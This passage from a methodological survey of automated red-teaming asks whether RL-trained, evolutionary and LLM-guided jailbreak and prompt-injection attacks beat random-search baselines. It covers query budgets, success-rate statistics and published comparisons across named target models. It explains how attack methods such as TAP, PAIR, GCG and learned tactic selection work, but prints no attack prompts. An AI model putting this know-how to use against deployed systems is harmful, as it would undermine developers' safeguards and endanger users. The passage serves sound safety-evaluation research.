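The last two most closely match the architecture-search tests, in which Yang and colleagues compared each method with random networks from its own search space. They also matter because feedback doesn't always help. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised injections over six rounds, given only how often each had succeeded. When the model was also told why attempts had failed and how the defence worked, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%.

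### When "random search" uses the scores

Many attack papers use the name "random search" for a method that learns from its results. The method in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) is hill climbing. It starts with a handwritten template and adds a string of tokens. At each of up to 10,000 steps, it changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change only if it raises a score based on the target model's word probabilities.

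Optimisation researchers have long used "random search" in this sense, so the name is legitimate. But a method that beats hill climbing has only beaten another method that uses feedback. The "random adaptive attack" that Chen and colleagues compared with AutoInject is also hill climbing, since it repeatedly alters 30% of the best string so far. It also replaces a language model with random token changes, so AutoInject's lead over it combines the effects of training and of writing sensible text, which makes the frozen model the better control.

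Saban (2026) later used the same method under the name "RL attacker" in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, an audit of published attacks on AI agents that operate a web browser. Saban judged it too costly to retrain AutoInject's actual RL attacker and instead took the random-suffix program from AutoInject's public code. That program trains no model. It starts with a string of random tokens, changes half of them each round and keeps the new string if it scores higher.

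The program failed in all 50 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 50 against GPT-5.4, at a total cost of about $10. According to Saban, each attempt scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because every attempt scored 0, the program never had an improvement to build on, so even its hill climbing went untested.

The budget was also small. Saban allowed five attempts for each combination of task and starting attack, and calls this comparable in scale to the baselines in *Learning to Inject*, but Chen and colleagues allowed about 260. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 50 attempts would all fail 61% of the time. The result shows only that a few random strings didn't help the handwritten attacks. Saban calls it a "ceiling" for RL attackers in one place and a "floor" in another, and says it doesn't show that RL attackers fail against these models.

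### What counts towards the budget

He and colleagues argue for measuring an attack's effort mainly in calls to the target model when the attacker can't see inside it. Every such attack has to call the target, whereas only some use an attacker model. Calls are also scarce, because providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Researchers can count calls exactly, but they can only guess how much computation a closed model uses. In this scheme, each separately generated reply counts as one call, even if several arrive together.

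Counting calls to the target can miss large differences in computation between attacks, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out. One attack tested in the paper uses gradients, which requires access to the model's weights. It ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 candidates, before the target generated one final reply. Counting only that reply would make the whole search look like a single attempt.

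Some methods reject or rewrite many prompts before sending one, so counting only target calls misses the attacker calls they use. He and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately from target calls. Random changes to a request use no attacker calls, while a frozen attacker uses at least one per prompt but needs no compute for updating the model.

When researchers have the target's weights, they can compare methods at equal total computation. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents design attack algorithms, gives every algorithm in its main comparison 10^17 arithmetic operations. Money is the most practical unit for a company choosing between methods, since it includes the cost of running the target, the attacker and the judge. But prices change, and a method that runs on an old graphics card may look cheaper than it would on rented hardware. If a paper reports target calls,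 attacker calls and computation separately, readers can apply their own prices.

The number of replies each attack can use can change which one wins. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed template with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. When the rewriting attack could use 25 replies and the template had one, rewriting led by 32 percentage points on one model. With up to five replies each, the template led by 50 points. For the second comparison, they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

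For this reason, a single budget isn't enough. Lindauer and Hutter recommend reporting architecture-search results as a function of the resources used, and He et al. do the same for attacks by plotting the success rate after each call. The curves show where one method overtakes another, and researchers don't have to agree on a budget in advance.

### Whether training counts

Suppose an RL attacker uses 20,000 target calls in training and then makes 10 attempts at each of 200 requests, which adds 2,000 calls for a total of 22,000. Suppose also that random search from the untrained attacker has a 3% chance of success on each attempt.

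If the RL attacker's 20,000 training calls are not counted, random search gets 10 attempts per request and breaks 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, of the requests. If they are counted, random search gets another 100 attempts per request, for a total of 110, and breaks about 96%. An RL attacker that breaks 80% of the requests easily beats the first baseline but falls short of the second.

The 20,000 calls in this example are modest. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used a batch of 128 at each training step, with five attacks per item. At 70 steps every four hours, one 15-hour pass through the training data took about 260 steps and generated about 168,000 attacks. If each attack went to the target once, the same number of calls would give random search 840 extra attempts at each of 200 requests.

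Lindauer and Hutter's rule for architecture search is to count resources from end to end. If a method runs several searches and then tests their winners to choose one, every search and every test counts. Under the same rule, a red-teamer who trains five attackers and reports the best has to count the calls for all five.

When Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with two RL attacks, they gave each method as many target runs as AutoDojo used in its six rounds, and counted the RL attacks' training runs toward that limit. The limit was below the budgets in the original RL papers. The published schedule for PISmith, one of the two RL attacks, was ten passes over 280 training cases with 16 attacks per case in each pass, or 44,800 attacks in total. Both RL attacks did better against nearly every defence when Ma and colleagues reran them on their published schedules. A small equal budget can therefore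 make RL look worse than it is, because the budget runs out when training has barely begun.

Papers also mix query counts per request with query counts for a whole training run. Chen and colleagues contrast AutoInject's limit of 260 queries with the 3,900 used by RL-Hammer, another RL attack. But 260 is the limit for one combination of user task and attacker's goal, while the 3,900 queries appear to cover training on 114 tasks. If so, RL-Hammer used only about 34 queries per task.

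Both ways of counting can be right, depending on the question. A company that tests one model on 200 requests pays for the training, so the baseline with 110 attempts is the relevant one, unless the company can reuse the attacker and spread the cost over more requests. An outsider whose account might be closed after ten harmful messages can't make 110 attempts. A paper should report both figures, along with the average number of calls each method used. In the example, random search would stop at its first success, so it would use only about 32 of its 110 calls on average.

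### When two success rates can be compared at all

A matched budget doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity and set two conditions for comparing success rates. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

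Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. Nobody would judge a new drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among patients who didn't, however large the trial was. Comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply is the same kind of error. In the Llama 2 case described earlier, the method judged on one reply had produced 500 versions of its attack along the way. They suggest it would have been better to count the method as successful if any of 392 of those versions succeeded.

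To make the underlying quantity clear, they ask researchers to specify what counts as a harmful reply, what population of requests the test set represents, what the attacker can see and do, and how the results of separate attempts combine into one result per request. A large part of the appeal of a no-feedback control is that it can share all of these specifications with the method it is compared with.

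Measurement can still go wrong if the requests are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten political requests from the set of 160 behind their 83% result. An answer would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were fine. Any method can "break" a request that the target has no reason to refuse, so such requests raise every method's score and shrink the visible gap between random search and a better strategy. The judge can also distort a comparison if its errors favour one method.

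### Turning draws into a success rate

An efficient way to measure a random baseline is to make many draws for each request and calculate the success rate for every smaller budget. Suppose N draws for one request produce c successes. The chance that n of those draws, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n).

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n draws from N, and C(N − c, n) is the number of ways to choose n draws that all failed. If there are fewer than n failures, the probability is 1. The success rate for the whole test is the average of this probability over all requests. With 100 draws and 3 successes, the chance of at least one success in 10 draws is 27.3%.

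Estimating p as c/N and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a result that is too low on average. With a true p of 3% and ten draws, this shortcut gives an average of 18% for ten attempts, when the right answer is 26%. The formula with combinations doesn't have this bias as long as the draws are independent, but it can't be used for budgets larger than N.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this formula and warns that the draws have to be different attempts. If the prompt never changes and the target always gives the same reply, 100 draws amount to one attempt. The formula also doesn't apply to the steps of an evolutionary or RL search, because each step depends on the ones before. To measure those methods, researchers have to rerun the whole search. The formula does apply to a trained attacker whose weights no longer change, provided that it doesn't see its earlier attempts.

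Random search levels off early when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds 6% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 3%, but random search can succeed on at most half the requests, whereas with a 3% chance on every request it would eventually succeed on nearly all of them.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 3% | Half at 6%, half at 0% |
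|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 23% |
| 50 | 78% | 48% |
| 110 | 96% | 50% |

The levelling-off can reverse the result of the training example. Random search with 110 attempts reaches 96% if every request is equally hard, which beats an RL attacker with an 80% success rate, but it trails that attacker by 30 points if the untrained attacker can never succeed on half the requests. For a given average success rate per attempt, random search does best when all requests are equally hard, so 96% is an upper limit.

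Real requests probably fall between these two cases. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models success after many random changes to a request as an average over requests whose difficulty varies smoothly. Earlier researchers had reported that the share of unbroken requests falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. In Biroli's model, the exponent changes as attempts accumulate. The model was fitted to runs of up to 100 attempts and predicted results for up to 10,000. The spread of difficulty differed greatly between the five target models tested, so two targets with the same one-attempt success rate could have very different rates after 100 attempts.

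A request that no draw breaks may still be breakable. If each attempt has a 3% chance of breaking a request, the request will survive 100 attempts about 5% of the time. Biroli keeps unbroken requests in the analysis as censored data, meaning that the number of attempts they need is known only to be larger than the number made. Dropping them, or calculating the typical number of attempts needed only from the requests that broke, would make the target look easier to break than it is.

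### Seeds, intervals and tuning

More draws from an untrained attacker make its result more precise, but they don't show how much a trained attacker's result depends on luck in training. Measuring that takes several complete training runs with different seeds. In one test, Chen and colleagues used three seeds and found success rates of 7.9% for AutoInject and 4.2% for RL-Hammer, each with a spread of nearly 6 points, which doesn't establish which is better on that target.

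The choice of requests adds a separate uncertainty, which He and colleagues estimate by bootstrapping over requests. They draw many new lists of the same length from the original requests, allowing repeats, and recalculate the success rate for each. Treating every attempt as independent evidence would make the result look too certain, because 100 attempts at one request provide little information about other requests. With a success rate near 50%, a 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points either way for 200 requests and 14 for 50. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests, as did Andriushchenko and colleagues.

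Running both methods on the same requests makes smaller differences detectable. Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one method succeeds and the other fails. If both methods succeed on the same 40 of 50 requests, the comparison depends on the other ten.

Tuning is harder to equalise. Lindauer and Hutter count the time spent choosing a method's settings as part of its running time. Random search has settings too, such as the temperature of the attacker and the target, the starting prompts and the strength of the random changes. If a researcher spends months improving an RL attacker but runs the baseline once with default settings, part of the measured difference comes from the extra tuning.

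*Claudini* shows one way to even this out, by giving each of its 25 baseline attacks 100 automatic trials of different settings. The tuning soon began to overfit, as results kept improving on the tuning examples but stalled on separate ones. A fair comparison would therefore give the random baseline and the learned attacker the same number of trials, choose the settings for both on one set of requests, and report success on another.

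## How do learned and evolutionary attacks fare against random ones?

Random attacks beat most attacks that search with a language model when the targets are older models and every method gets 100 calls. Against newer models, with 20 calls, random attacks do far worse. Learning methods have beaten random draws from their own pools of candidates where researchers have compared the two, but the size of the gain depends on what the researchers count as a success.

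### Eleven attacks with equal calls

He and colleagues ran 11 published attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with at most 100 calls to the target per request. Their random attack repeatedly changes random characters in the request until one version works. It uses no attacker model and ignores the target's earlier replies. Seven of the other attacks search with an attacker model, and three use short lists of handwritten templates. The targets ran at temperature 0, so the random attack couldn't benefit from random variation in their replies.

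The table gives success rates for six of the attacks. TAP grows a tree of prompts and prunes the weak branches, PAIR repeatedly revises one prompt, and AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm. ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request and then places it in a prepared scenario.

| Attack | Average of five targets | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
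| Random changes | 81.3% | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 70.3% | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 29.5% |

Of the seven attacks that use an attacker model, only ReNeLLM had a higher average than random changes. But the averages depend heavily on the choice of targets. Random changes averaged 11 points higher than TAP only because of two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. On the other three targets, TAP averaged 90% and random changes averaged 81%. On GPT-4o, five of the seven attacks beat random changes.

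Rainbow Teaming trails mainly because it scored 0% on gpt-oss-120b. On the other four targets it averaged 82.4%, close to the 83.9% for random changes. When He and colleagues used a different attacker model, Rainbow Teaming reached 22% on gpt-oss-120b, so the 0% is weak evidence about evolutionary search in general.

The same swap raised AutoDAN's average from 27.7% to 49.0%. Both attacker models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have helped several methods. The random attack uses no attacker model, yet its average fell from 81.3% to 78.4% in the second set of results. That drop is presumably due to luck in the random changes, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little.

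He and colleagues counted every call to the target, including those that some methods use to warm up. However, none of the 11 attacks trains an attacker model with RL, so the results don't test that approach. They also don't isolate the effect of evolutionary selection, because AutoDAN and Rainbow Teaming write prompts with a language model, whereas the random attack alters characters. The gap between them therefore mixes the effects of selection and a different proposal distribution.

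### The winner changes with the budget

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led random changes by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100 calls. He et al. found the same pattern on JailbreakBench, a separate set of 100 requests, when averaging over the same five targets.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
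| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Random changes | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |

The first column shows results after one call, when an attack hasn't yet seen any reply to the request. ReNeLLM's 31-point lead over random changes there must therefore come from how it writes prompts. ReNeLLM makes attacker calls to write its prompts, which the random attack never does. To break 60% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed one target call per request but about 17 attacker calls.

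A set of eight handwritten templates, tried in a fixed order, also did well. It averaged 90.7% on HarmBench, more than random changes and more than every attack that used an attacker model except ReNeLLM. No count of calls includes the work of writing those templates, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Random changes did much worse on newer (though no longer current) models. With 20 calls per request on JailbreakBench, they succeeded on 7% of requests against GPT-5, 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the same three models, TAP reached 50%, 12% and 43%, and ReNeLLM reached 31%, 54% and 21%.

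Part of the drop could come from a change of judge. He and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, for the older targets and GPT-4o with a strict scoring guide for the newer ones. Both judges scored the eight fixed templates on the two gpt-oss models, which allows a rough check. The templates' success rate was only 3 points lower under GPT-4o on one model and 6 points lower on the other. Random changes still reached 33% and 36% on the gpt-oss models under GPT-4o, so the newer targets do seem harder for this attack. It is unknown whether the attack would catch up with 100 calls, as it did on the older models.

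### Counting computation instead of calls

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared three attacks by the computation they use. The random attack picks one of eight fixed templates at each step, regardless of earlier results. PAIR is the guided attack, and GCG uses the target's gradients to adjust a string of tokens added to the request. The researchers gave each attack ten steps per request and ran everything with ten seeds. The table shows the computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests, in trillions of arithmetic operations per request, for six of the nine models on which they ran all three.

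| Target | Random templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 52 | never | never |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 26 | 72 | 504 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 | 31 | never |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 25 | 45 | 189 |

Random templates needed the least computation on all nine models, but PAIR sometimes reached a higher success rate. After ten steps, PAIR led random templates by 98% to 86% on Qwen3 4B and by 75% to 67% on Tulu 3 after preference training, but random templates led by 90% to 79% on the final version of Tulu 3. Random templates therefore suit an attacker who wants some successes with little computation, while PAIR may work better for one who wants to succeed on nearly every request.

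The random attack could have been stronger. Ten random picks from eight templates include only about six different ones on average, so trying each template once would cover all eight with fewer calls. Ten steps were also too few to test GCG well. The gradient attack that Nguyen and colleagues examined ran for 250 steps.

None of these attacks trains an attacker in advance, so the computation covers the whole search. It doesn't cover the human work that went into the eight templates, and that work may be the main reason random choice among them does so well.

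### Better prompts or more replies?

An attack that makes many attempts can succeed because its prompts improve or because it gets more chances. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects. The researchers ran five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, on four models with at most 8 billion parameters, and saved the prompt from every step. They then drew many replies to each saved prompt, so they could compare early and late prompts given the same number of replies.

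With 50 replies per prompt, GCG's later prompts were consistently better than its first, as were PAIR's to a lesser extent. The other attacks gained little from their search. On two of the models, AutoDAN had less room to improve than the other attacks because its handwritten templates already worked well at the first step.

Sampling extra replies also took far less computation than extra search. One optimisation step used as much computation as 35 replies for PAIR, 92 for GCG and 322 for AutoDAN. When Beyer and colleagues moved computation from search to sampling without changing the total, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points. That figure compares search plus many replies with search plus a single reply, so it doesn't show that sampling without search is enough.

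One of their experiments tests sampling without an attack. Given only the plain request, Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one harmful reply in 50 samples for 46% of requests, and in 1,000 samples for 65%. After 250 steps of GCG with a new objective, 50 samples were enough for 84%. GCG therefore found prompts that drew harmful replies to some requests for which 1,000 samples without an attack had produced none.

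But the computation was far from equal. Each step of GCG uses as much computation as 92 replies, so 250 steps use as much as 23,000 replies. In a fairer comparison, a shorter run of five GCG steps followed by 50 replies broke 64% of requests, using roughly as much computation as 510 replies, whereas plain sampling broke 65% with 1,000. GCG may have had a small advantage there, but plain sampling had already broken 46% with 50 replies, so it can't have been far behind at 510.

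### Learning which candidates to try

In the comparisons so far, the guided and random attacks had different designs. Two studies instead kept the pool of candidates fixed and changed only the rule for picking from it, as the fairest architecture-search baselines did.

The older one is *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Its method chooses from large pools of chat messages, some written by people and some by language models. It sends a few at random to a chatbot, fits a statistical model to predict which others will draw an offensive reply, then sends the most promising ones and updates the model. It also favours messages unlike those that have already worked. The baseline draws messages from the same pool at random. Each method could send 20,000 messages to BlenderBot, an early open chatbot, including any used for learning.

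The table gives the share of messages that drew an offensive reply. It includes the simple rule of scoring every message in the pool for offensiveness and sending the most offensive first, which needs no feedback from the chatbot. In the last column, the learning method could also use those scores.

| Pool of messages | Random | Learning | Most offensive first | Learning with offensiveness scores |
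|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom, a language model | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by OPT-66B, a language model | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversations meant to provoke a chatbot | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

Learning beat random draws on every pool, by a factor of two to thirteen, and the messages it found were slightly more varied. But the simple rule beat learning without the scores on three of the five pools. When both had the scores, learning added less than one percentage point on the three pools of human conversations. Beating random draws therefore showed that the messages differed in predictable ways, but it did not show that a method needed the chatbot's replies to predict those differences.

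Some of the percentages are also low because the pool has too few messages that work. The Empathetic Dialogues pool has about 63,000 messages, and if 2.8% of them work, no method could have found more than about 1,760, or 8.8% of 20,000. The learning method's 7.0% would be about four-fifths of that maximum.

Lee and colleagues reported higher success rates with a version that also edits the messages, including 39.1% on the Bloom pool. Editing enlarges the search space, and their random baseline made no edits, so the version's lead over that baseline combines the effects of editing and learning.

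In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models with modern safety training. Their random baseline, WildTeaming, randomly pairs one of 50,500 requests with one of 13,311 tactics, and an attacker model turns the pair into a prompt. They kept the same requests, tactics, attacker model, target and judge, and added a small neural network that predicts which pairs will work. In each trial, the network scores 500 random pairs and the attacker model gets the highest-scoring one. The network learns from the result before the next trial.

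Both methods had 10,000 trials, and the network began untrained, so the trials it used to learn counted toward its total. The scores included some deliberate randomness, which led the network to try pairs for which its predictions were uncertain. Zymet and colleagues tested one setting with a lot of this exploration and one with little.

| Target and measure | Random pairs | Learning, much exploration | Learning, little exploration |
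|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B: successful attacks | 2,521 | 3,626 | 5,673 |
| Mistral 7B: different requests broken | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B: successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Llama 3 70B: different requests broken | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: successful attacks | 1,830 | 2,465 | 5,579 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: different requests broken | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

With little exploration, learning produced five times as many successful attacks on Llama 3 70B as random pairs did, but it broke only 22% more requests, because the network kept trying new tactics on the same easily broken requests. More exploration reduced the number of successful attacks but broke 53% more requests than random pairs did. A developer who wants training examples might prefer little exploration, while one who wants to know how many requests are unsafe would prefer more.

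Combining three tactics in each prompt instead of one makes the search space far larger. With three tactics, the learned attack succeeded on 53% more distinct requests than random selection on Mistral 7B and 59% more on Llama 3.3 70B, even with little exploration. With one tactic, it succeeded on 9% and 8% more. But its lead in the number of successful attacks was smaller with three tactics. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had about three times as many successes as random selection with one tactic and about twice as many with three.

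Some of what the network learned carried over to other models. When trained only on Mistral 7B, it succeeded on Llama 3 70B in 18.4% of trials with much exploration and 25.4% with little, compared with 8.8% for random pairs. These figures leave out the 10,000 training trials on Mistral, which is reasonable if the attacker can practise on an open model before attacking a different one.

Zymet and colleagues also reported success on 100% of HarmBench requests for Mistral 7B and 93.4% for Llama 3 70B, against 97.6% and 67.2% for the best published attack in their comparison. This result is weaker evidence for learning because the test allowed up to 150 attempts per request, did not count the 10,000 training trials and had no random baseline. In the main experiment, random pairs worked 8.8% of the time on Llama 3 70B. If they worked that often on every HarmBench request, 150 random attempts per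 request would succeed on practically all of them. Some requests are harder than others, so the actual random success rate would be lower, but it might not be far below 93.4%.

### Training the attacker with RL

The remaining tests trained a model with RL and then compared it with an untrained or random version, without charging for the training.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports such a test on Qwen3-8B, an open model. The trained and untrained attackers received the same detailed instructions, each with a goal, a specific example and a suggested approach. On the kinds of goal used in training, the trained attacker that did best on a separate validation set succeeded 85% of the time, against 33.89% for the untrained model.

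On goals not used in training, the trained attacker chosen by validation reached 29.35%, compared with 20.87% without training. The best trained attacker reached 37.8%, but it was picked from several by its score on those same goals. A user would have to choose by validation, and so could expect a gain nearer 8 points than 17. All the results come from single training runs. On a few of the new goals, both models scored zero because the generated instructions no longer matched what the automatic checks tested for.

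These are success rates for one attempt, so the untrained model is a baseline for random sampling rather than random search. If every instruction had the same 20.87% chance of success, two independent attempts by the untrained model would succeed 37.4% of the time, almost as often as one attempt by the best trained attacker. That figure would be lower if some instructions were harder than others, but a few extra attempts might still close much of the gap between the two models.

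The trained attacker chosen by validation would also need roughly 1.2 million attempts on new goals to make up for the calls used in training. It went through the training data three times and generated about 500,000 attacks. With that many calls on the new goals, the untrained model would have found about 104,000 successes. The trained attacker finds about 85 more successes per 1,000 attempts than the untrained model.

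Training didn't increase the diversity of successful attacks either; the untrained model's were slightly more diverse. Adding a reward for diversity improved both diversity and success on new goals in one run but made training collapse in another.

RL might help more in a conversation, where the attacker can respond to a refusal. Villalta, Lopez and Correa tested this in a Stanford course project, *Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*. At each turn, their RL policy chose one of five ways to alter the prompt, and a language model made the change. The baseline picked among the same five at random. The target was a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each method had 100 conversations of each length tested.

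| Maximum turns | Random choice | RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 43% | 47% |
| 5 | 44% | 52% |
| 8 | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 57% |

RL did worse than random search at one turn and better in longer conversations, as one would expect if it had learned to use the target's replies. The samples are too small to establish that. A 12-point gap at ten turns would turn up about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good. Random search's measured success rate also fell from 52% within eight turns to 45% within ten, which reflects noise, because the true rate can't fall when more turns are allowed.

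The students also trained a version without access to earlier turns, and it did no better than random choice. But the project is a reasonable argument for a larger experiment and not much more, because each version had only 30 test conversations, with 18 successes against 14. The comparison also leaves out the target calls used in training, which numbered up to 12,000. The judge sometimes counted a reply as unsafe merely because the target repeated part of the attacker's prompt.

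### Comparisons still missing

Zymet and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence in this section that feedback helps at an equal budget. But their network only chooses among ready-made ingredients, and the attacker model that writes the prompts never changes. None of the studies above gives an untrained attacker as many independent calls as an RL attacker used in training and testing combined, then compares the number of requests on which each succeeds. AutoInject's frozen-model control comes closer, but it covers only prompt injection.

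The direct test for evolutionary attacks would be to run AutoDAN or Rainbow Teaming with random selection, which He and colleagues didn't do. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a partial control for REPRO, randomising only the choice of mutation strategy.

Another gap in the evidence is that every comparison in this section targeted older or fairly small models, except the 20-call runs on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random changes did worst in those 20-call runs, which included neither an RL attacker nor random draws from a capable language model.

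## Where does searching for prompts differ from searching for architectures?

Random attacks did worst against the newest models, and the architecture-search results gave no reason to expect this. A random network from the DARTS space reaches about 97% accuracy with the standard training recipe, whereas the same random attack can succeed on most requests to one model and almost none to another. This is one of seven differences between the two problems. Some strengthen the case for a random baseline in red-teaming, and others weaken it or make the baseline harder to run.

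### Successful prompts can be common or very rare

Engineers usually narrow an architecture space until most of its designs work, but no one can narrow the space of prompts once for every target, because the prompts that succeed depend on the target. Biroli's fitted figures imply that, on one Qwen model, a random attempt at a typical request succeeds about half the time before instruction tuning and about 1% of the time afterwards, according to a lenient automated judge.

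If each draw succeeds independently with probability p, random search needs 1/p draws on average to get its first success.

| Chance of success per draw | Average draws to first success | Chance of any success in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

If 2% of randomly drawn prompts succeed, random search is a serious competitor, and a paper that leaves it out may credit its algorithm with successes that random search would also have found. If only one in a million succeeds, any method that succeeds even once will beat random search, but the comparison is less informative about the size of the advantage. Because 1,000 failed draws show only that the random success rate is probably below 0.3%, the guided method might be a hundred times better or a hundred thousand times better.

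Forecasting can partly fill this gap. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to estimate how a much larger set of the same kind would perform. For each prompt in the sample, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the target's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in the larger set.

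The prediction assumes that the exponent of the best prompt's elicitation probability moves toward zero by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts typically has a probability of 10^−6 and the best of 1,000 has 10^−5, a change of one sixth in the exponent. The exponent would then be about −4.2 for 10,000 prompts and −3.5 for 100,000, so the best of 100,000 prompts would work about once in 3,000 tries.

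Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that a language model had written to obtain information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error for a developer.

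They also used the method to choose between two attacker models, one that could write more prompts for the same budget and one that wrote better prompts. Following the forecast led to the better choice in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. A researcher who can't run a full random baseline could use such a forecast to estimate whether random search would catch up if given a bigger budget.

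The forecast holds only for more prompts from the same source. It can extend a random baseline, but it can't predict how an RL attacker will do, because that attacker changes tactics after seeing the replies. Its accuracy also depends on the curve used. When Biroli predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts, Biroli's own curve was off by a factor of at most about 1.2, an earlier researcher's curve by up to 2, and a simple power law by up to 20.

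*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for estimating a rare probability directly, using a model's internal activations to steer sampling towards rare outcomes. These estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but making them requires access to the model's internals.

If random prompts resemble what real users send, their success rate also shows how often failures would occur in practice. A guided search doesn't show this because, as Jones and colleagues point out, an optimiser can find failures too rare ever to come up.

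### A refusal may reveal nothing

In architecture search, even a poor network gets an accuracy score that can be compared with others, and 94.1% is better than 94.0%. A red-teaming attempt often produces only a refusal, which can look the same whether the prompt nearly worked or was far from working.

The elicitation probability behind that refusal can still vary. A developer who can read the model's word probabilities may be able to see it rise from one in a billion to one in ten million, but an outsider who sees only replies would need tens of millions of attempts to notice the change.

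The effect on reinforcement learning is easy to calculate from a system described by Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They trained an attacker against a financial-services guardrail, which is software that screens what goes into and comes out of a language model. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. Training compares each attack's reward r with the rewards of the other attacks on the same goal:

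A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 12 attacks earn the same reward, A is zero for each and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

With a yes-or-no reward and a 2% chance of success per attack, 78% of such groups would contain no successes. If the chance were one in a million, a run of 50 rounds, or 2,400 attacks, would have about a 0.2% chance of containing any. The RL attacker is doing random search until its first success.

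Liu, Kemik and colleagues address this by giving partial credit. Their judge scores replies on a scale, so partial engagement with a request scores higher than a refusal. Some systems also have a filter that can block a prompt before the model sees it. For these systems, they give a refused prompt an intermediate score, above a blocked one, so that the attacker can learn when it has got past the filter.

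Partial credit helps a search only if the prompts that earn it are closer to succeeding. In the NAS-Bench-101 space, researchers could check that similar architectures had similar accuracies. Red-teamers usually assume that similar prompts get similar results.

Coarse feedback therefore strengthens the case for a random baseline. It may have given a guided method almost nothing to learn from, in which case the method's successes came from the attacker model and the number of attempts. A control run without feedback would show whether the feedback helped.

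### Attempts are cheap, but access is limited

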